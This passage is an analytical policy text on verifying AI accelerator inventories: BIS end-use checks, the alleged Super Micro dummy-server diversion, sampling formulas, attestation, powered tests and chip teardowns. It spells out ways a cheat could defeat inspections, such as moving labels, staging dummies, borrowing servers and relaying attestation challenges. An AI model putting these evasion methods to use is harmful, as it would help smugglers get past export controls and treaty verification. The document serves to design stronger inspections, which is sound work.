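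Software can also infer from power use and network traffic whether chips are training a model. Ansari cites classifiers that recognised AI training with 95 percent accuracy across ten types of model. Nobody had systematically tested them against operators who were trying to disguise their work, as a cheating state would.

All these methods depend on inspectors knowing which chips they are monitoring and where those chips are. Cabling limits on 10,000 accelerators achieve little if 390 of them are dummies and the real ones are running in another building. Inspectors therefore need an inventory check, whatever else the agreement requires. The cheapest one compares the serial numbers on the hardware with those in the register.

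## Reading serial numbers on exported AI chips

The United States restricts exports of advanced AI chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that enforces export controls, already sends officers to foreign buyers to check that goods are where they should be and are used for the stated purpose. These visits, called end-use checks, are the closest working example of sighting, although BIS picks shipments that look risky instead of drawing a random sample.

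### How an end-use check works

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) completed 1,840 end-use checks in 73 countries in the fiscal year that ended in September 2025, according to its *Annual Report to Congress*. It made 54 of them before shipment, to find out whether a buyer was reliable, and 1,786 afterwards. The total is more than half the number of visits IAEA inspectors made in 2023, but it covers every kind of controlled goods, so AI accelerators account for only part of it.

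Export control officers stationed at American embassies and consulates made about 88 percent of the checks. In fiscal years 2022 and 2023, BIS had 11 officers and one analyst abroad and sent special agents from the United States to cover other countries, according to its reply to the U.S. Department of Commerce Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement* (2026). Grunewald and Fist (2025), in *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority*, counted only six officers for all of East, South and Southeast Asia. BIS had a budget of $191 million in 2025, and Avellar (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, reports that the administration has requested $450 million for fiscal year 2027.

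BIS made 2,988 checks in fiscal years 2022 and 2023 together. If the 11 officers made 88 percent of them, as they did in 2025, each made about 120 a year. That leaves about two working days per check, including travel and the written report, so the visit itself probably lasts no more than a day. IAEA inspectors spent an average of about four and a half calendar days in the field per visit in 2023.

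BIS specialists choose the shipments by searching export records, licenses and intelligence reports. They then notify the foreign government, the company or both, and try to get the license, export declaration, air waybill, invoice, and a description or pictures of the goods from the exporter. The officer visits the buyer, looks for the goods, collects evidence and recommends a rating. "Favorable" means the buyer is using the goods as the license allows, and "unfavorable" means there are signs of a violation, such as diversion to someone else. "Unverified" means the officer could not complete the check, perhaps because the company refused access or could not be found.

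An invoice or waybill need not list serial numbers, and an officer who doesn't have them can only count boxes of the right kind. BIS's records are also incomplete. The Office of Inspector General reviewed 157 checks related to Russia and Belarus, and for 111 of them the central file lacked shipping records or other supporting evidence. For seven, the specialists could not find any documents, not even the officer's trip report. Most of the 157 checks had gone badly, so the files for ordinary checks may be more complete.

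The auditors also found that BIS checks less than 1 percent of exported items each year and recommended that it work out how many high-risk shipments to check. BIS replied that most American exports fall outside its authority, which is a fair objection to the percentage. It also refused to set a number, arguing that a target would make officers rush.

The formula for imperfect tests supports part of that argument, since an agency that doubled its visits and halved the chance of recognising a fake on each one would gain nothing. But without a target for what the checks should detect, BIS can't tell whether 1,840 is too few. Choosing suspicious shipments is sensible when the suspicions are well founded, but it doesn't yield a detection probability. The specialists also used different methods, with one searching shipments from the past 12 months and another from the past five years.

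### What a matched number proves

When a label on a server matches the list, the officer knows only that an object with that label was there at that moment. The match doesn't establish that the manufacturer built the object, that it has accelerators inside, or that it will still be there the next day.

A cheat can fool a check of outer labels by peeling the label off a real server and sticking it on something else, or by showing inspectors the same machine at two sites on different days. He can also remove the accelerators and leave the server in place, since the outer label identifies only the server. A typical server for AI training holds eight accelerators, and their own serial numbers are behind a lid and often under heat sinks.

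American prosecutors allege that smugglers used dummies and moved labels on a large scale. In March 2026 they charged three people with conspiring to send servers with restricted Nvidia chips to China through a company in Southeast Asia. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology*, the company bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025. Servers worth at least $510 million allegedly went to China in about three weeks in the spring of 2025. Grunewald and Fist cite a reported smuggling order of 2,400 H100s for $120 million, or $50,000 each. At that price, the servers shipped in those three weeks would have held about 10,000 accelerators, twice as many as the 5,000-chip hidden site in the treaty proposals.

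The manufacturer's own compliance staff audited the buyer in August 2025. Prosecutors say that the defendants set up thousands of dummy servers for inspection, which were non-working replicas, while the real ones were already in China. Some of the dummies allegedly appeared again when the Commerce Department came to inspect. Before that visit, one defendant and a broker allegedly used a hair dryer to loosen labels and serial number stickers, fixed them to the dummies and their boxes, and repacked the dummies in the manufacturer's packaging.

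Ting-Wei Sun, the contractor accused of preparing the dummies, pleaded guilty in October 2026 to four counts, including conspiracies to violate export controls and to obstruct justice. The indictment alleges that the staging took place in December 2025 and that Sun lied to the Commerce officer during the visit (AsiaOne, *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*, 2026). Super Micro, which built the servers, is not a defendant. Its co-founder Yih-Shyan Liaw is also charged and denies the accusations (Constantin, *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*, 2026).

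The Justice Department credits the case to an FBI investigation in which Commerce agents took part, and has not explained what first aroused suspicion. Its account relies on the defendants' encrypted messages and on surveillance footage of the two men preparing the dummies. It describes the staging for the Commerce visit as an attempt to pass inspection, so the case does not prove that the officer was fooled. But it suggests that people with a lot of money at stake expected replicas with the right stickers to satisfy both a government officer and the manufacturer's own auditors, who knew the product.

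The deception was easier because the servers were supposedly in storage. Boxed servers aren't expected to be running, so a replica that can't be switched on doesn't raise suspicion. Avellar suggests estimating a chip's location from how quickly it responds to signals from trusted computers, but notes that this method reveals little while chips are being shipped or stored in warehouses. Inspectors might therefore treat stored servers as a separate stratum and check them more closely than those in use.

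### The manufacturer's list

Inspectors can't tell from reading a label that it has been moved, but a list of serial numbers from the manufacturer limits what a cheat can do with a moved label. An operator who supplies the list himself can leave out machines he has sold. If the manufacturer's list gives the serial number of every accelerator and the server it shipped in, inspectors can ask to see machines the operator might have left out. They can also spot invented serial numbers, because the manufacturer never issued them.

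Makers don't have such a list for their whole output. Grunewald and Fist write that American chip companies often don't know where their chips end up, partly because the law gives them little reason to ask. They propose that sellers notify BIS of every export, re-export and change of ownership of a controlled chip. These notices would amount to a registry that BIS could sample.

The registry would start with a large gap. Smugglers brought an estimated 140,000 chips into China in 2024 alone, with a plausible range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand.

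American rules are moving some way towards a registry. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), an interim rule from November, exporters need a license to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil because of the risk of diversion. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if they meet certain reporting requirements. The license applications and reports would give BIS a record of each shipment's intended recipient.

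A manufacturer's records are also useful when a machine turns up in the wrong place. When a server with banned Nvidia chips was found in Shanghai, its manufacturer, Gigabyte, said it had shipped the machine to Malaysia, according to TechSpot's *Gigabyte says server with banned Nvidia chips found in Shanghai was shipped* (2026). With that information, investigators know which buyer to visit and which other machines from the same order to look for.

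When operators replace failed accelerators, the serial numbers inside a server no longer match the factory record. If 1 percent of the records were out of date, inspectors who read 1,272 accelerator numbers would find about 13 mismatches and have to investigate each one. The records will match the installed chips only if operators report every replacement.

### Surprise, borrowing and seals

The two men in the Super Micro case allegedly prepared the dummies before the inspection. Advance notice gives cheats time to do this, but BIS normally announces its visits because its officers need the host country's cooperation. Even announced visits are difficult in China. Grunewald and Fist cite reports that Chinese law and a US-China agreement limit what BIS can investigate there.

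The problem became more pressing in January 2026, when BIS began to consider licenses for sales of Nvidia's H200 to China. Tang and Tran (2026) say in *A Changing Export Control Landscape* that the conditions on those licenses will be hard to audit once the chips have arrived. They suggest using rough location signals from the chips to decide which ones to check more closely.

Short-notice inspections help most against large diversions. Suppose two people need five minutes to relabel and repack each dummy. Preparing 2,000 would take them 167 hours. The draft superintelligence treaty limits notice for challenge inspections to 24 hours, so inspectors would arrive with most of that work undone. Preparing 17 would take less than an hour and a half. Inspectors should also wait until they arrive to draw the sample, so that the cheat has to prepare a dummy for every missing server, including those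 the inspectors won't check.

An operator can also fill gaps by borrowing real machines. Suppose he declares 1,250 servers at each of two sites and has secretly sold 17 from the first. He brings over 17 servers from the second site before inspectors visit the first, then returns them before inspectors visit the second. The inspectors could check every server at both sites without finding a gap.

The IAEA faces the same problem where a state has several facilities with similar nuclear material. Its inspectors carry out simultaneous inspections, visiting two or more facilities at the same time or within a short period, so that the operators cannot present the same material twice. Borrowing is harder with chips because a borrowed server has the wrong serial number, so the cheat has to relabel it for the first visit and change the label back for the second. This is tedious but possible with a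 hair dryer to loosen the labels.

Simultaneous visits need a lot of staff. Six officers, each working alone, could visit at most six sites at once, and that would leave no one to cover the rest of Asia. Inspectors who can't visit every site can choose sites at random and keep the choice secret. If they visit 5 of an owner's 20 sites and he has collected all the gaps at one site, they have at most a 25 percent chance of visiting it. If the gaps stay there, the chance of visiting that site at least once reaches 90 percent after eight such rounds.

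Seals let inspectors visit sites one after another. After checking the servers at the first site, they seal the racks, or the boxes if the servers are in storage, and remove the seals after visiting the last site. The operator would have to break a seal to move a server to another site and have it counted again. This works well for boxed servers. In a running data center, technicians have to open racks to replace failed parts, so either the seals could stay on for only a few days or the operator would have to log each opening and let a camera record it.

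These measures do little against dummies. Simultaneous visits prevent a cheat from using the same dummies twice, but he can afford to make many more, because a replica case presumably costs a tiny fraction of the $400,000 that eight H100s would bring at the smuggler's price.

Avellar proposes that BIS accredit independent auditors, since its own staff can't keep up with the volume of exports. This would get more machines checked, but an auditor who only reads labels would be as easy to deceive as a BIS officer doing the same. A remote video inspection would be even easier to stage, and Avellar warns that a cheat could use AI to fabricate the video.

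Even a full count can miss substituted chips. The U.S. Commerce and Justice departments are investigating Megaspeed, a company in Singapore, according to their *Joint Statement from Department of Commerce and Department of Justice* (2026). Megaspeed says that it cooperated with American inspections and takes export controls seriously. It has hired an American law firm to lead a "comprehensive census" of its GPUs, according to CNA's *Nvidia customer Megaspeed says it cooperated with US inspections* (2026). A census removes the risk that missing chips fall outside the sample, but whether the counters would recognise a substitute depends on how closely they examine each machine.

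### What sighting can detect

Inspectors can do sighting in two ways. They can read the server's outer label, which might take a minute, or they can open the server and read the number on each accelerator, which might take 15 minutes and interrupts its work. The item to sample in either case is the server, because a cheat who wants 130 accelerators, enough to perform 10^24 FLOP in 90 days, does best by emptying whole servers. He needs only 17. At a site with 1,250 servers, the sample-size formula gives

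n = 1,250 × (1 − 0.1^(1/17)) = 158.3

so inspectors check 159 servers for a 90 percent chance of detection. Drawing accelerators one by one would hardly change the work. The formula then gives 176 accelerators, spread over about 165 servers. Reading 159 outer labels would take less than three hours and fit into a visit as short as those BIS makes. Opening 159 servers would take about 40 hours.

An inspector who reads only a server's outer label will notice if the whole server is missing, but not if a cheat has removed the accelerators inside, even all eight of them. An inspector who opens the server can see a single empty slot, which lowers the detection threshold to one eighth of the server's accelerators, provided the cheat hasn't filled the slot with an imitation.

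The identification probabilities below are rough estimates for planning. An inspectorate could replace them with measured values by testing its inspectors on a mixture of real and fake servers.

| What the cheat has done | Outer label only | Server opened, accelerator numbers read |
|---|---|---|
| Removed the server and left a gap | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Removed the accelerators and left the real server | 0.05 | 0.95 |
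| Put an empty dummy with the right label in its place | 0.1 | 0.95 |
| Put in a dummy with imitation accelerators and copied numbers | 0.1 | 0.3 |

A gap is hard to overlook, and the 0.98 allows for misread numbers and mixed-up racks. BIS's experience suggests even simple visits uncover crude cheating. Of 676 checks related to Russia and Belarus in 2022 and 2023, officers rated 38 unfavorable and 94 unverified. In one unverified case, the company had no premises in Hong Kong, where the buyer was supposed to be.

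The estimate of 0.1 for dummies comes from the Super Micro allegations. It isn't zero because an inspector might still notice that a box is too light or a label has been moved. The 0.3 is based on the assumption that an inspector with the lid open sometimes spots poor workmanship, but isn't an engineer and doesn't remove the heat sinks.

Checking more servers would not make up for these low values the way it does for an instrument's random errors. A cheat will probably have all his dummies made in the same workshop, so an inspector who accepts one will accept the others. If the inspector has a 10 percent chance of recognizing this type of dummy, his chance of detecting the theft is at most 10 percent even if he reads the label on all 1,250 servers, and about 9 percent with a sample of 159. The systematic error in the uranium plant limits detection in the same way.

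A planner who follows the IAEA's pessimistic convention would assume that reading outer labels always finds a missing server and never finds a dummy. The cheat then has no reason to leave a gap, because a dummy lets him take the same eight accelerators from each server at little extra cost. He still has to falsify 17 servers, so the test that recognises dummies has to cover the same 159 servers. That leaves no label-only checks, as with the viewer in the pond of pressurized water reactor fuel. Inspectors would still read the label on every server they test, to know which entry on the list it is.

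## Powered tests of accelerators

The dummies in the Super Micro case were non-working replicas, which an inspector could have exposed by trying to switch one on. A cheat who expects that test will prepare a better substitute, such as a server full of older accelerators that identify themselves as newer ones. Whether a powered test reveals the substitute depends on what the inspector measures and how much genuine accelerators vary. The United States already requires a powered test for some exports, but it is meant to catch chips that are too powerful, while a treaty inspector would mostly look for chips that are too weak.

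### Testing chips sold to China

In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security opened the way to H200 sales to China and Macau by agreeing to judge license applications case by case instead of presuming it would refuse them (*Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*, 2026). To be covered by the policy, a chip must have a total processing performance (arithmetic speed adjusted for the precision of the numbers) below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth (the rate at which it exchanges data with its memory) below 6,500 gigabytes per second. Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X both qualify. An independent laboratory must review every shipment before it leaves the United States.

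The laboratory must have its headquarters in the United States, do the testing there, and earn nothing from the export except its fee. It must confirm that the chip's total processing performance, memory bandwidth, memory capacity and speed of links to other chips are "at or below" the figures in the license application. The exporter chooses the laboratory, so a laboratory that wants repeat business has a reason to be lenient, but BIS can withdraw its qualification at any time.

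BIS does not specify how many units to test. The laboratory may pick a representative sample from each batch, and a smaller sample is less likely to include a false accelerator. Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries*, citing the Financial Times, reports that the two companies had each received roughly 10,000 H200s by August 2026. If a laboratory tests 100 accelerators from a shipment of 10,000, about 230 must be false for it to have a 90 percent chance of testing at least one of them. If it tests 10, about a fifth of the shipment must be false for the same chance.

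Cost is a poor reason for leaving the number open. BIS approved licenses for more than 879,000 Nvidia and AMD chips between December 2025 and May 2026, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026), although the records don't confirm any deliveries. Testing 1 percent of them, eight at a time for an hour, would take one test server about 1,100 hours. The chips go through an American laboratory partly so that the United States can collect a 25 percent tariff, as Tang and Tran explain.

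A laboratory could also miss a chip that was moderately more powerful than its licence allows. Total processing performance is a theoretical peak that assumes the chip runs at its highest clock speed. *ClusterBench* (Ujeniya, Eitzinger and colleagues, 2026) lists a top clock speed of 1.98 gigahertz for the H100 and a base speed of 1.6, which is 19 percent lower. Under heavy load, power limits push the clock below its top speed. A chip 15 percent over its licensed figure could therefore measure below that figure and pass, unless the laboratory compared it with genuine chips under the same load.

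The Bureau of Industry and Security announced that the testing would verify "performance and security", but its criteria for laboratories list only performance. A laboratory can meet the criteria without looking for modified firmware or added components. Its work also ends before the chips leave the country, so it can't help an officer later check whether a server in Shenzhen still contains them.

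### Reported identity and secret keys

An inspector at a data center would start by reading the accelerator's model name, serial number and memory size, which a standard software tool displays within seconds. This exposes empty slots and non-working replicas. It also exposes a genuine server with another machine's label, because the serial number stored in the electronics won't match the one on the label.

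Otherwise the name an accelerator reports is weak evidence, because the reply passes through the accelerator's firmware, the driver and the server's operating system, all of which the operator controls. Someone who can edit any one of these can make an older accelerator appear under a newer name, with a serial number copied from the register.

A cryptographic check, called attestation, is harder to fake. Nvidia fuses a key into each H100 during manufacture, and the chip verifies signed firmware when it starts, as Ansari describes. The inspector sends the chip a new random number each time, so a cheat can't replay an old reply. The chip signs the number and a record of its firmware with the secret key, and the inspector checks the signature against the manufacturer's record of that chip. Attestation exposes an older model passed off as a newer one, and it can expose altered firmware. In commercial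 use, a protected area of the server's main processor checks the reply, but an inspector should check it on his own laptop because the server belongs to the operator.

A valid signature shows that a chip with the right key answered, but that chip may not be in the slot the inspector is looking at. A dummy could forward the random number over the network to the real accelerator in another building and return its signature. Timing the reply would reveal a distant relay, since light in optical fiber needs about a millisecond to travel 100 kilometers and back. A relay to an accelerator one kilometer away adds only a hundredth of a millisecond, which the chip's response time could easily hide.

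A cheat might also extract the key and put it in a dummy. Ansari cites the protected areas in Intel's processors, where researchers repeatedly found weaknesses that let an attacker learn secrets by observing or disturbing the processor. He says attestation that could withstand a state with physical access to the chips still needs research. If someone broke the signature method itself, the chips would have to be replaced, because the method is built into them.

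In inspections between rival states, the manufacturer is also a weak point, because a government could order a company under its jurisdiction to issue valid keys for dummies, whose signatures would then be genuine. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, a draft design for inspections between hostile powers, assumes that neither side will trust commercial vendors to resist foreign governments or their own. No part of its system therefore depends on signing keys or tamper-evident seals alone, and it relies on guards, cameras and control of the wiring. Attestation is still useful because it takes seconds and forces a cheat to attack the key or the connection. A failed reply is grounds for suspicion, but a correct one gives only partial reassurance.

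### Memory, speed and power

Measurements are harder to forge than names because a substitute accelerator has to perform the task being measured. The inspector can test memory size by filling the memory with random numbers and reading them back. An accelerator with less memory than it reports will lose some of them. The numbers must be random because a cheat could store a repeating pattern in much less space.

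Ujeniya and colleagues measure memory bandwidth with a program that repeatedly computes a = b + c × d over long arrays, so that moving the data takes most of the time. Measuring bandwidth is the best way to tell apart models that share a processor design. The H200, for example, has the same arithmetic speed as the H100 but larger and faster memory, so an H100 declared as an H200 would pass a test of arithmetic speed but fail the bandwidth test.

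The test of arithmetic speed multiplies large matrices, which keeps the chip's calculating units close to their limit and resembles much of the work in AI training. Each test program runs for at least ten minutes, long enough to stress the component. In double precision, an H100 has a peak speed of 33.45 trillion operations per second and its predecessor, the A100, 19.4 trillion, so an A100 disguised as an H100 would be about 42 percent too slow. If the agreement limits how chips connect, the inspector can also have all the accelerators in a server exchange data at once, which exposes a variant with slower links.

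Inspectors can use power draw as a cross-check. An H100 can draw up to 700 watts and an A100 up to 400, so a server with eight A100s disguised as H100s would draw up to 2.4 kilowatts less than a genuine one. A dummy that passes its calculations to another machine will also draw too little, unless the cheat has fitted it with a heater. The inspector should put his own meter on the server's supply cable rather than rely on the H100's internal counters for power and operations. Ansari points out that firmware can reach these counters and that they were designed for debugging, not to resist tampering.

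The inspector also has to check the power settings. *Green500* (2026) describes how a team limited the power of a cluster's accelerators to prepare it for the Green500, a ranking of supercomputers by energy efficiency. At 450 watts, the accelerators ran 11 percent slower and used 20 percent less energy. An honest operator who does this to save electricity will appear to have slow chips unless the inspector restores the normal limit before the test.

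### How much identical accelerators differ

A slow result is suspicious only if genuine accelerators rarely produce one. Chips of the same model vary in speed because of small differences in manufacture and because power and temperature limits lower the clock speed of some more than others. *PAL* (2024) reports significant differences within five clusters of 400 to 27,000 identical GPUs. *AI Benchmark Democratization and Carpentry* (2025) reports that results vary more for programs that depend more on arithmetic.

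Ujeniya and colleagues measured 304 A100s at a German supercomputing center from November 2025 to July 2026. Matrix multiplication speeds varied by less than 5 percent between the 5th and 95th percentiles. Memory bandwidth, measured on 160 of the A100s, varied by less than 0.05 percent and was just as stable on H100s and H200s. Memory tests are steadier because they don't push the chip to its power limit, so the clock doesn't slow down.

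The spread is much larger across a big company's data centers. In *PRISM* (Golden, Kuchnik and colleagues, 2025), researchers at Meta and Harvard timed matrix multiplications on more than 20,000 Nvidia GPUs of four different models. The variation among accelerators ranged from 1.64 to 14.04 percent, depending on the hardware and its surroundings. Heat was a large part of the cause, and temperature limits in the software accounted for 76 percent of the clock-speed changes tracked during repeated runs. Among 286,212 H100s working at full load, average clock speeds ranged from about 945 to 1,980 megahertz. Those chips weren't all running the same program, so the figures overstate the spread that a fixed test would find.

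### Setting the alarm limit

These figures determine the smallest shortfall a test can detect. If the speeds are normally distributed, the range from the 5th to the 95th percentile covers 3.29 standard deviations, so a 5 percent range means a standard deviation of about 1.5 percent.

If the inspector accepts a 1 percent false alarm rate for each accelerator, the alarm limit lies 2.33 standard deviations, or 3.5 percent, below the average for the model. The site in the sighting example has 1,250 servers with eight accelerators each, so a sample of 159 servers contains 1,272 accelerators. Even if the operator were honest, the inspector would expect about 13 false alarms on every visit.

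He can instead choose a 1 percent chance of any false alarm during the whole visit. Each accelerator can then have only about an 8 in a million chance of causing one, which moves the limit to 4.32 standard deviations, or 6.6 percent. The IAEA's planning rule of four standard deviations would give nearly the same figure. An accelerator that is exactly 6.6 percent too slow will fail half the time. For a 95 percent chance of failing, the shortfall must be 1.645 standard deviations larger, or 9.1 percent in total.

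The table applies the same calculation to the other measurements, treating each published figure as a range from the 5th to the 95th percentile.

| Measurement | Spread (percent) | Alarm limit (percent below average) | Shortfall detected 95 percent of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory bandwidth, Ujeniya and colleagues | 0.05 | 0.07 | 0.09 |
| Matrix multiplication, lowest figure from Golden and colleagues | 1.64 | 2.2 | 3.0 |
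| Matrix multiplication, Ujeniya and colleagues | 5 | 6.6 | 9.1 |
| Matrix multiplication, highest figure from Golden and colleagues | 14.04 | 18 | 25 |

Golden and colleagues describe the variation in training times as the gap between the median and the 95th percentile. If their 14.04 percent is that gap, the standard deviation doubles and the alarm limit rises to 37 percent. A disguised A100, 42 percent below an H100, would then fail only about three times in four, though it would fail practically every time in a well-cooled site.

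The inspector can reduce the spread by fixing the clock speed. Ujeniya and colleagues found that differences in speed closely followed differences in clock frequency, so accelerators that all run at a modest fixed clock should perform almost identically. Golden and colleagues held some of their accelerators at 1,200 megahertz, so administrators can do this. But 1,200 megahertz would be a poor choice for the inspection, because an H100 at that clock has a peak speed of about 20.3 trillion operations per second, only 4 percent more than an A100 at its own top speed. An A100 that kept running at top speed despite the command would perform almost like an H100. At the H100's base clock of 1.6 gigahertz, the gap is 28 percent.

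Inspectors who return to a site can also compare each accelerator with its own earlier result. Ujeniya and colleagues found that the speed of a single component varied by less than 1 percent over time. If that is again a range from the 5th to the 95th percentile, two measurements of the same accelerator should agree to within about 1.9 percent at the same false alarm rate. Two different accelerators of the same model would differ by more than that over a third of the time, so the comparison could catch some swaps of one genuine chip for another. The comparison only works under steady conditions. *Architectural Trade-offs in the Energy-Efficient Era* (2026) reports variation of under 5 percent within one GPU across time and different power limits, and Golden and colleagues found up to 6.46 percent between repeated runs of a single calculation.

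Assuming a normal distribution is risky at 8 in a million, and most real false alarms will probably come from faults. The *Green500* team noticed that some servers behaved differently and, with the vendor's help, traced this to defects in the thermal pads meant to carry heat away from the H100s. An inspector who saw the same thing might suspect cheating. Repeating the test wouldn't settle the matter, because a chip that is slow for a physical reason tends to stay slow. Replacing the pads or moving the accelerator to a cooler slot would settle it, because a genuine chip should then recover, unlike a weaker model of chip.

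Both sides need to agree on those steps before the first inspection. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* explains that inspections won't deter a state that can pass off every anomaly as a malfunction, and that the agreement will collapse if the state's rival treats every malfunction as a violation. Accelerators that don't start raise the same problem, because genuine ones also fail and an operator could claim that his dummies were just broken. Inspectors should therefore set dead accelerators aside for closer examination instead of dropping them from the sample.

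### Choosing the workload and cutting the connections

If the inspector always multiplies the same matrices, the operator can prepare a dummy that returns stored answers after a plausible delay. The inspector should generate the matrices from random numbers chosen on the spot and make each result the input for the next multiplication, so that no step can be skipped. He can run the same sequence on a reference accelerator of known origin and compare the final results. He also needs his own clock, because software on the operator's server could slow the server's clock to make a slow run appear fast.

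These precautions fail if the dummy can pass the work to a real accelerator. The random numbers that start the sequence and the final result are small enough to send over almost any connection, so the stolen chips could do the computation at the hidden site where they now run. The operator would lose the use of those chips for only ten minutes. The inspector therefore has to unplug the server's network cables before the test and check for radio transmitters.

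If the inspector tests a server's eight slots one after another, a single real accelerator could do the work for all of them. Testing all eight at once would leave each slot with only an eighth of the expected speed in that case. It takes no longer than testing one, and Ujeniya and colleagues already test the accelerators in a server this way.

Control of the software is harder to negotiate. The inspector would want to start the server from his own drive, or move the accelerators into his own server. The operator would fear that the inspector's equipment might copy a trained model or leave something behind. The operator could reduce the first risk by removing the server's drives and clearing its memory before the test, and by keeping the inspector's drive afterward. The draft system overview treats processors and most software as untrustworthy to any side that did not make them, so the two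 sides might have to choose the test equipment at random from a stock that neither controls.

The identification probabilities below are rough planning estimates, like those for sighting.

| False item | Operator's software, network connected | Inspector's software and workload, server isolated |
|---|---|---|
| Dummy that does not start | 0.95 | 0.99 |
| Older model with an altered name | 0.5 | 0.98 |
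| Dummy that passes work to a real accelerator elsewhere | 0.05 | 0.9 |
| Genuine accelerator with a change that leaves its performance intact | 0 | 0 |

If inspectors don't control the software and the connection, a powered test mostly catches crude dummies. If they do, a cheater needs a device that performs like the declared model, and the cheapest such device is often the declared model itself. No powered test could find the change in the last row, because finding it would require examining the chip's interior in a laboratory.

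### Time and lost service

The ten-minute run is a small part of the work. The operator first has to move his jobs off the server. The inspector then disconnects the cables, starts his own software, runs the tests and hands the server back. If this takes half an hour of an inspector's time per server, 159 servers need about 80 hours, or ten working days for one person, compared with less than three hours to read their outer labels. Moving the accelerators into the inspector's own test server might take two hours for each set of eight, or about 320 hours in total.

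The lost computing time costs little by comparison. *Trump Opens H200 Exports to China with 25% Surcharge*, an article by the data center contractor Introl, gives H200 rental prices of $2.15 to $6.00 an hour. At those prices, taking 1,272 accelerators out of service for an hour each would cost about $2,700 to $7,600.

Interrupting a training run costs more, because its accelerators work in step and all wait for the slowest. If the inspector removes one server from a run that uses 10,000 accelerators and there is no spare, an hour's delay wastes $21,500 to $60,000 of computing time. Removing servers one at a time over several days would repeat that loss, so an inspector should take servers from the same run together or test during planned maintenance. Ujeniya and colleagues test their entire cluster every two weeks, so such pauses are compatible with normal operation.

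An inspector could also run the ten-minute test on all 10,000 accelerators at once. At the same prices, the lost service would cost $3,600 to $10,000. No accelerator could substitute for another, because all of them would be busy. But the inspector couldn't isolate 1,250 servers one by one in that time. He would have to cut the site's outside connections instead, and use cameras and guards to verify that nobody restored them during the test.

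## Laboratory teardown of sampled chips

A powered test can't reveal an altered circuit that leaves an accelerator's performance intact, such as one that disables the monitoring an agreement requires. Inspectors need a teardown to find it. Laboratories routinely use teardowns to identify an AI chip's make and model, but nobody has published a check of every circuit in an AI chip.

### From X-ray to circuit diagram

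The laboratory starts with tests that don't damage the chip. An X-ray of the closed package shows the number and size of the dies, the pieces of silicon that carry the circuits, but not the circuits themselves. According to *Using a 4-megapixel hybrid photon counting detector* (2026), the semiconductor industry has no good way to image details below 500 nanometres quickly in its own laboratories without damaging the chip. The instrument described in the paper took just over ten hours to record about 1,200 cubic micrometres of an old type of chip, although less than two hours would have given similar quality.

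X-rays from a particle accelerator show finer detail. In *Attentional Ptycho-Tomography (APT) for three-dimensional nanoscale X-ray imaging* (2022), researchers at Argonne National Laboratory in the United States scanned a 25 by 93 by 4 micrometre piece of a more modern chip in 12.5 hours. At the same rate, scanning the processor die of an H100, which covers about 814 square millimetres, would take about 500 years.

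The laboratory therefore has to open the package. *SoK* (Karadağ, Klix and colleagues, 2026) reviews 187 publications on hardware reverse engineering and describes the usual order of work. Technicians dissolve plastic packages with acid, or mill off the metal lid if several dies share one package. They often destroy one specimen by cutting through all its layers to see the material and thickness of each. They then strip the layers from another specimen one at a time, using chemicals, polishing or ion beams. They have to keep the surface flat and stop before they damage the next layer.

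After each step they photograph the exposed layer with a scanning electron microscope. Hepp, Ludwig and colleagues (2026), in *CRESS*, report up to 1,000 pictures per layer. Software joins the pictures, stacks the layers, and traces the wires and transistors to produce a netlist, which lists the chip's logic gates and the connections between them. A single job often produces hundreds of gigabytes of images, according to *SAMSEM* (2026).

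Karadağ and colleagues estimate that the preparation and imaging equipment costs millions of dollars. Mistakes in preparation can't be undone, so a perfect result takes several specimens of the same chip. Each H100 destroyed is worth about $31,000 at the price used in the draft superintelligence treaty.

A laboratory that only needs to identify a chip can stop much earlier. According to heise online's *Surprise*, the Canadian firm TechInsights bought an accelerator card made by the Chinese company Huawei, ground down its processor and found technology from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC. It later opened several samples of a newer Huawei accelerator, the Ascend 910C. According to Bloomberg's *Huawei Used TSMC, Samsung, SK Hynix Components in Top AI Chips* (2025), it concluded that TSMC had made the dies, and also found components from Samsung and SK Hynix. TechInsights sells such findings,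 including *Huawei Ascend 910 AI Processor Digital Floorplan Analysis*, which covers the manufacturing process, wiring layers and main circuit blocks of an earlier model. Work at this level would easily distinguish an H100 from a disguised A100.

### How parts buyers look for counterfeits

Companies that buy electronic parts from brokers already divide their effort between cheap and destructive tests. Many of the parts they worry about are old chips that someone has removed from scrap, sanded and relabeled. The main standard is the *AS6171 Test Methods Standard* (2016) from SAE International, an engineering standards body. It applies when a buyer uses parts that come from a broker or have no documented history back to the manufacturer.

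Azarian (2022), in *SAE AS6171*, explains how the standard works. He chairs the committee that maintains it. An engineer rates the risk from the supplier, the part and the product it will go into, and assigns one of five tiers, from very low to critical. The tier determines the tests. The moderate tier is also the default when nobody has rated the risk. Under its sample test set, the laboratory divides a lot as follows:

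| Test | Parts tested |
|---|---|
| General visual inspection | Every part |
| Detailed visual inspection, dimensions, signs of a new label or surface | A sample |
| X-ray picture, and X-ray analysis of the materials | A sample |
| Electrical test at room temperature | A sample |
| Opening the package and inspecting the die | A sample |

The laboratory does the cheapest, easiest and most effective tests first, according to PJLA's *AS6171 Working Document* (2023), a checklist for assessors of test laboratories. The sample sizes come from an American military specification for microcircuits. One plan covers lots of more than 200 parts and another covers smaller lots, and neither allows any failures. If the laboratory suspects that any part is counterfeit, it stops and asks the customer whether to continue.

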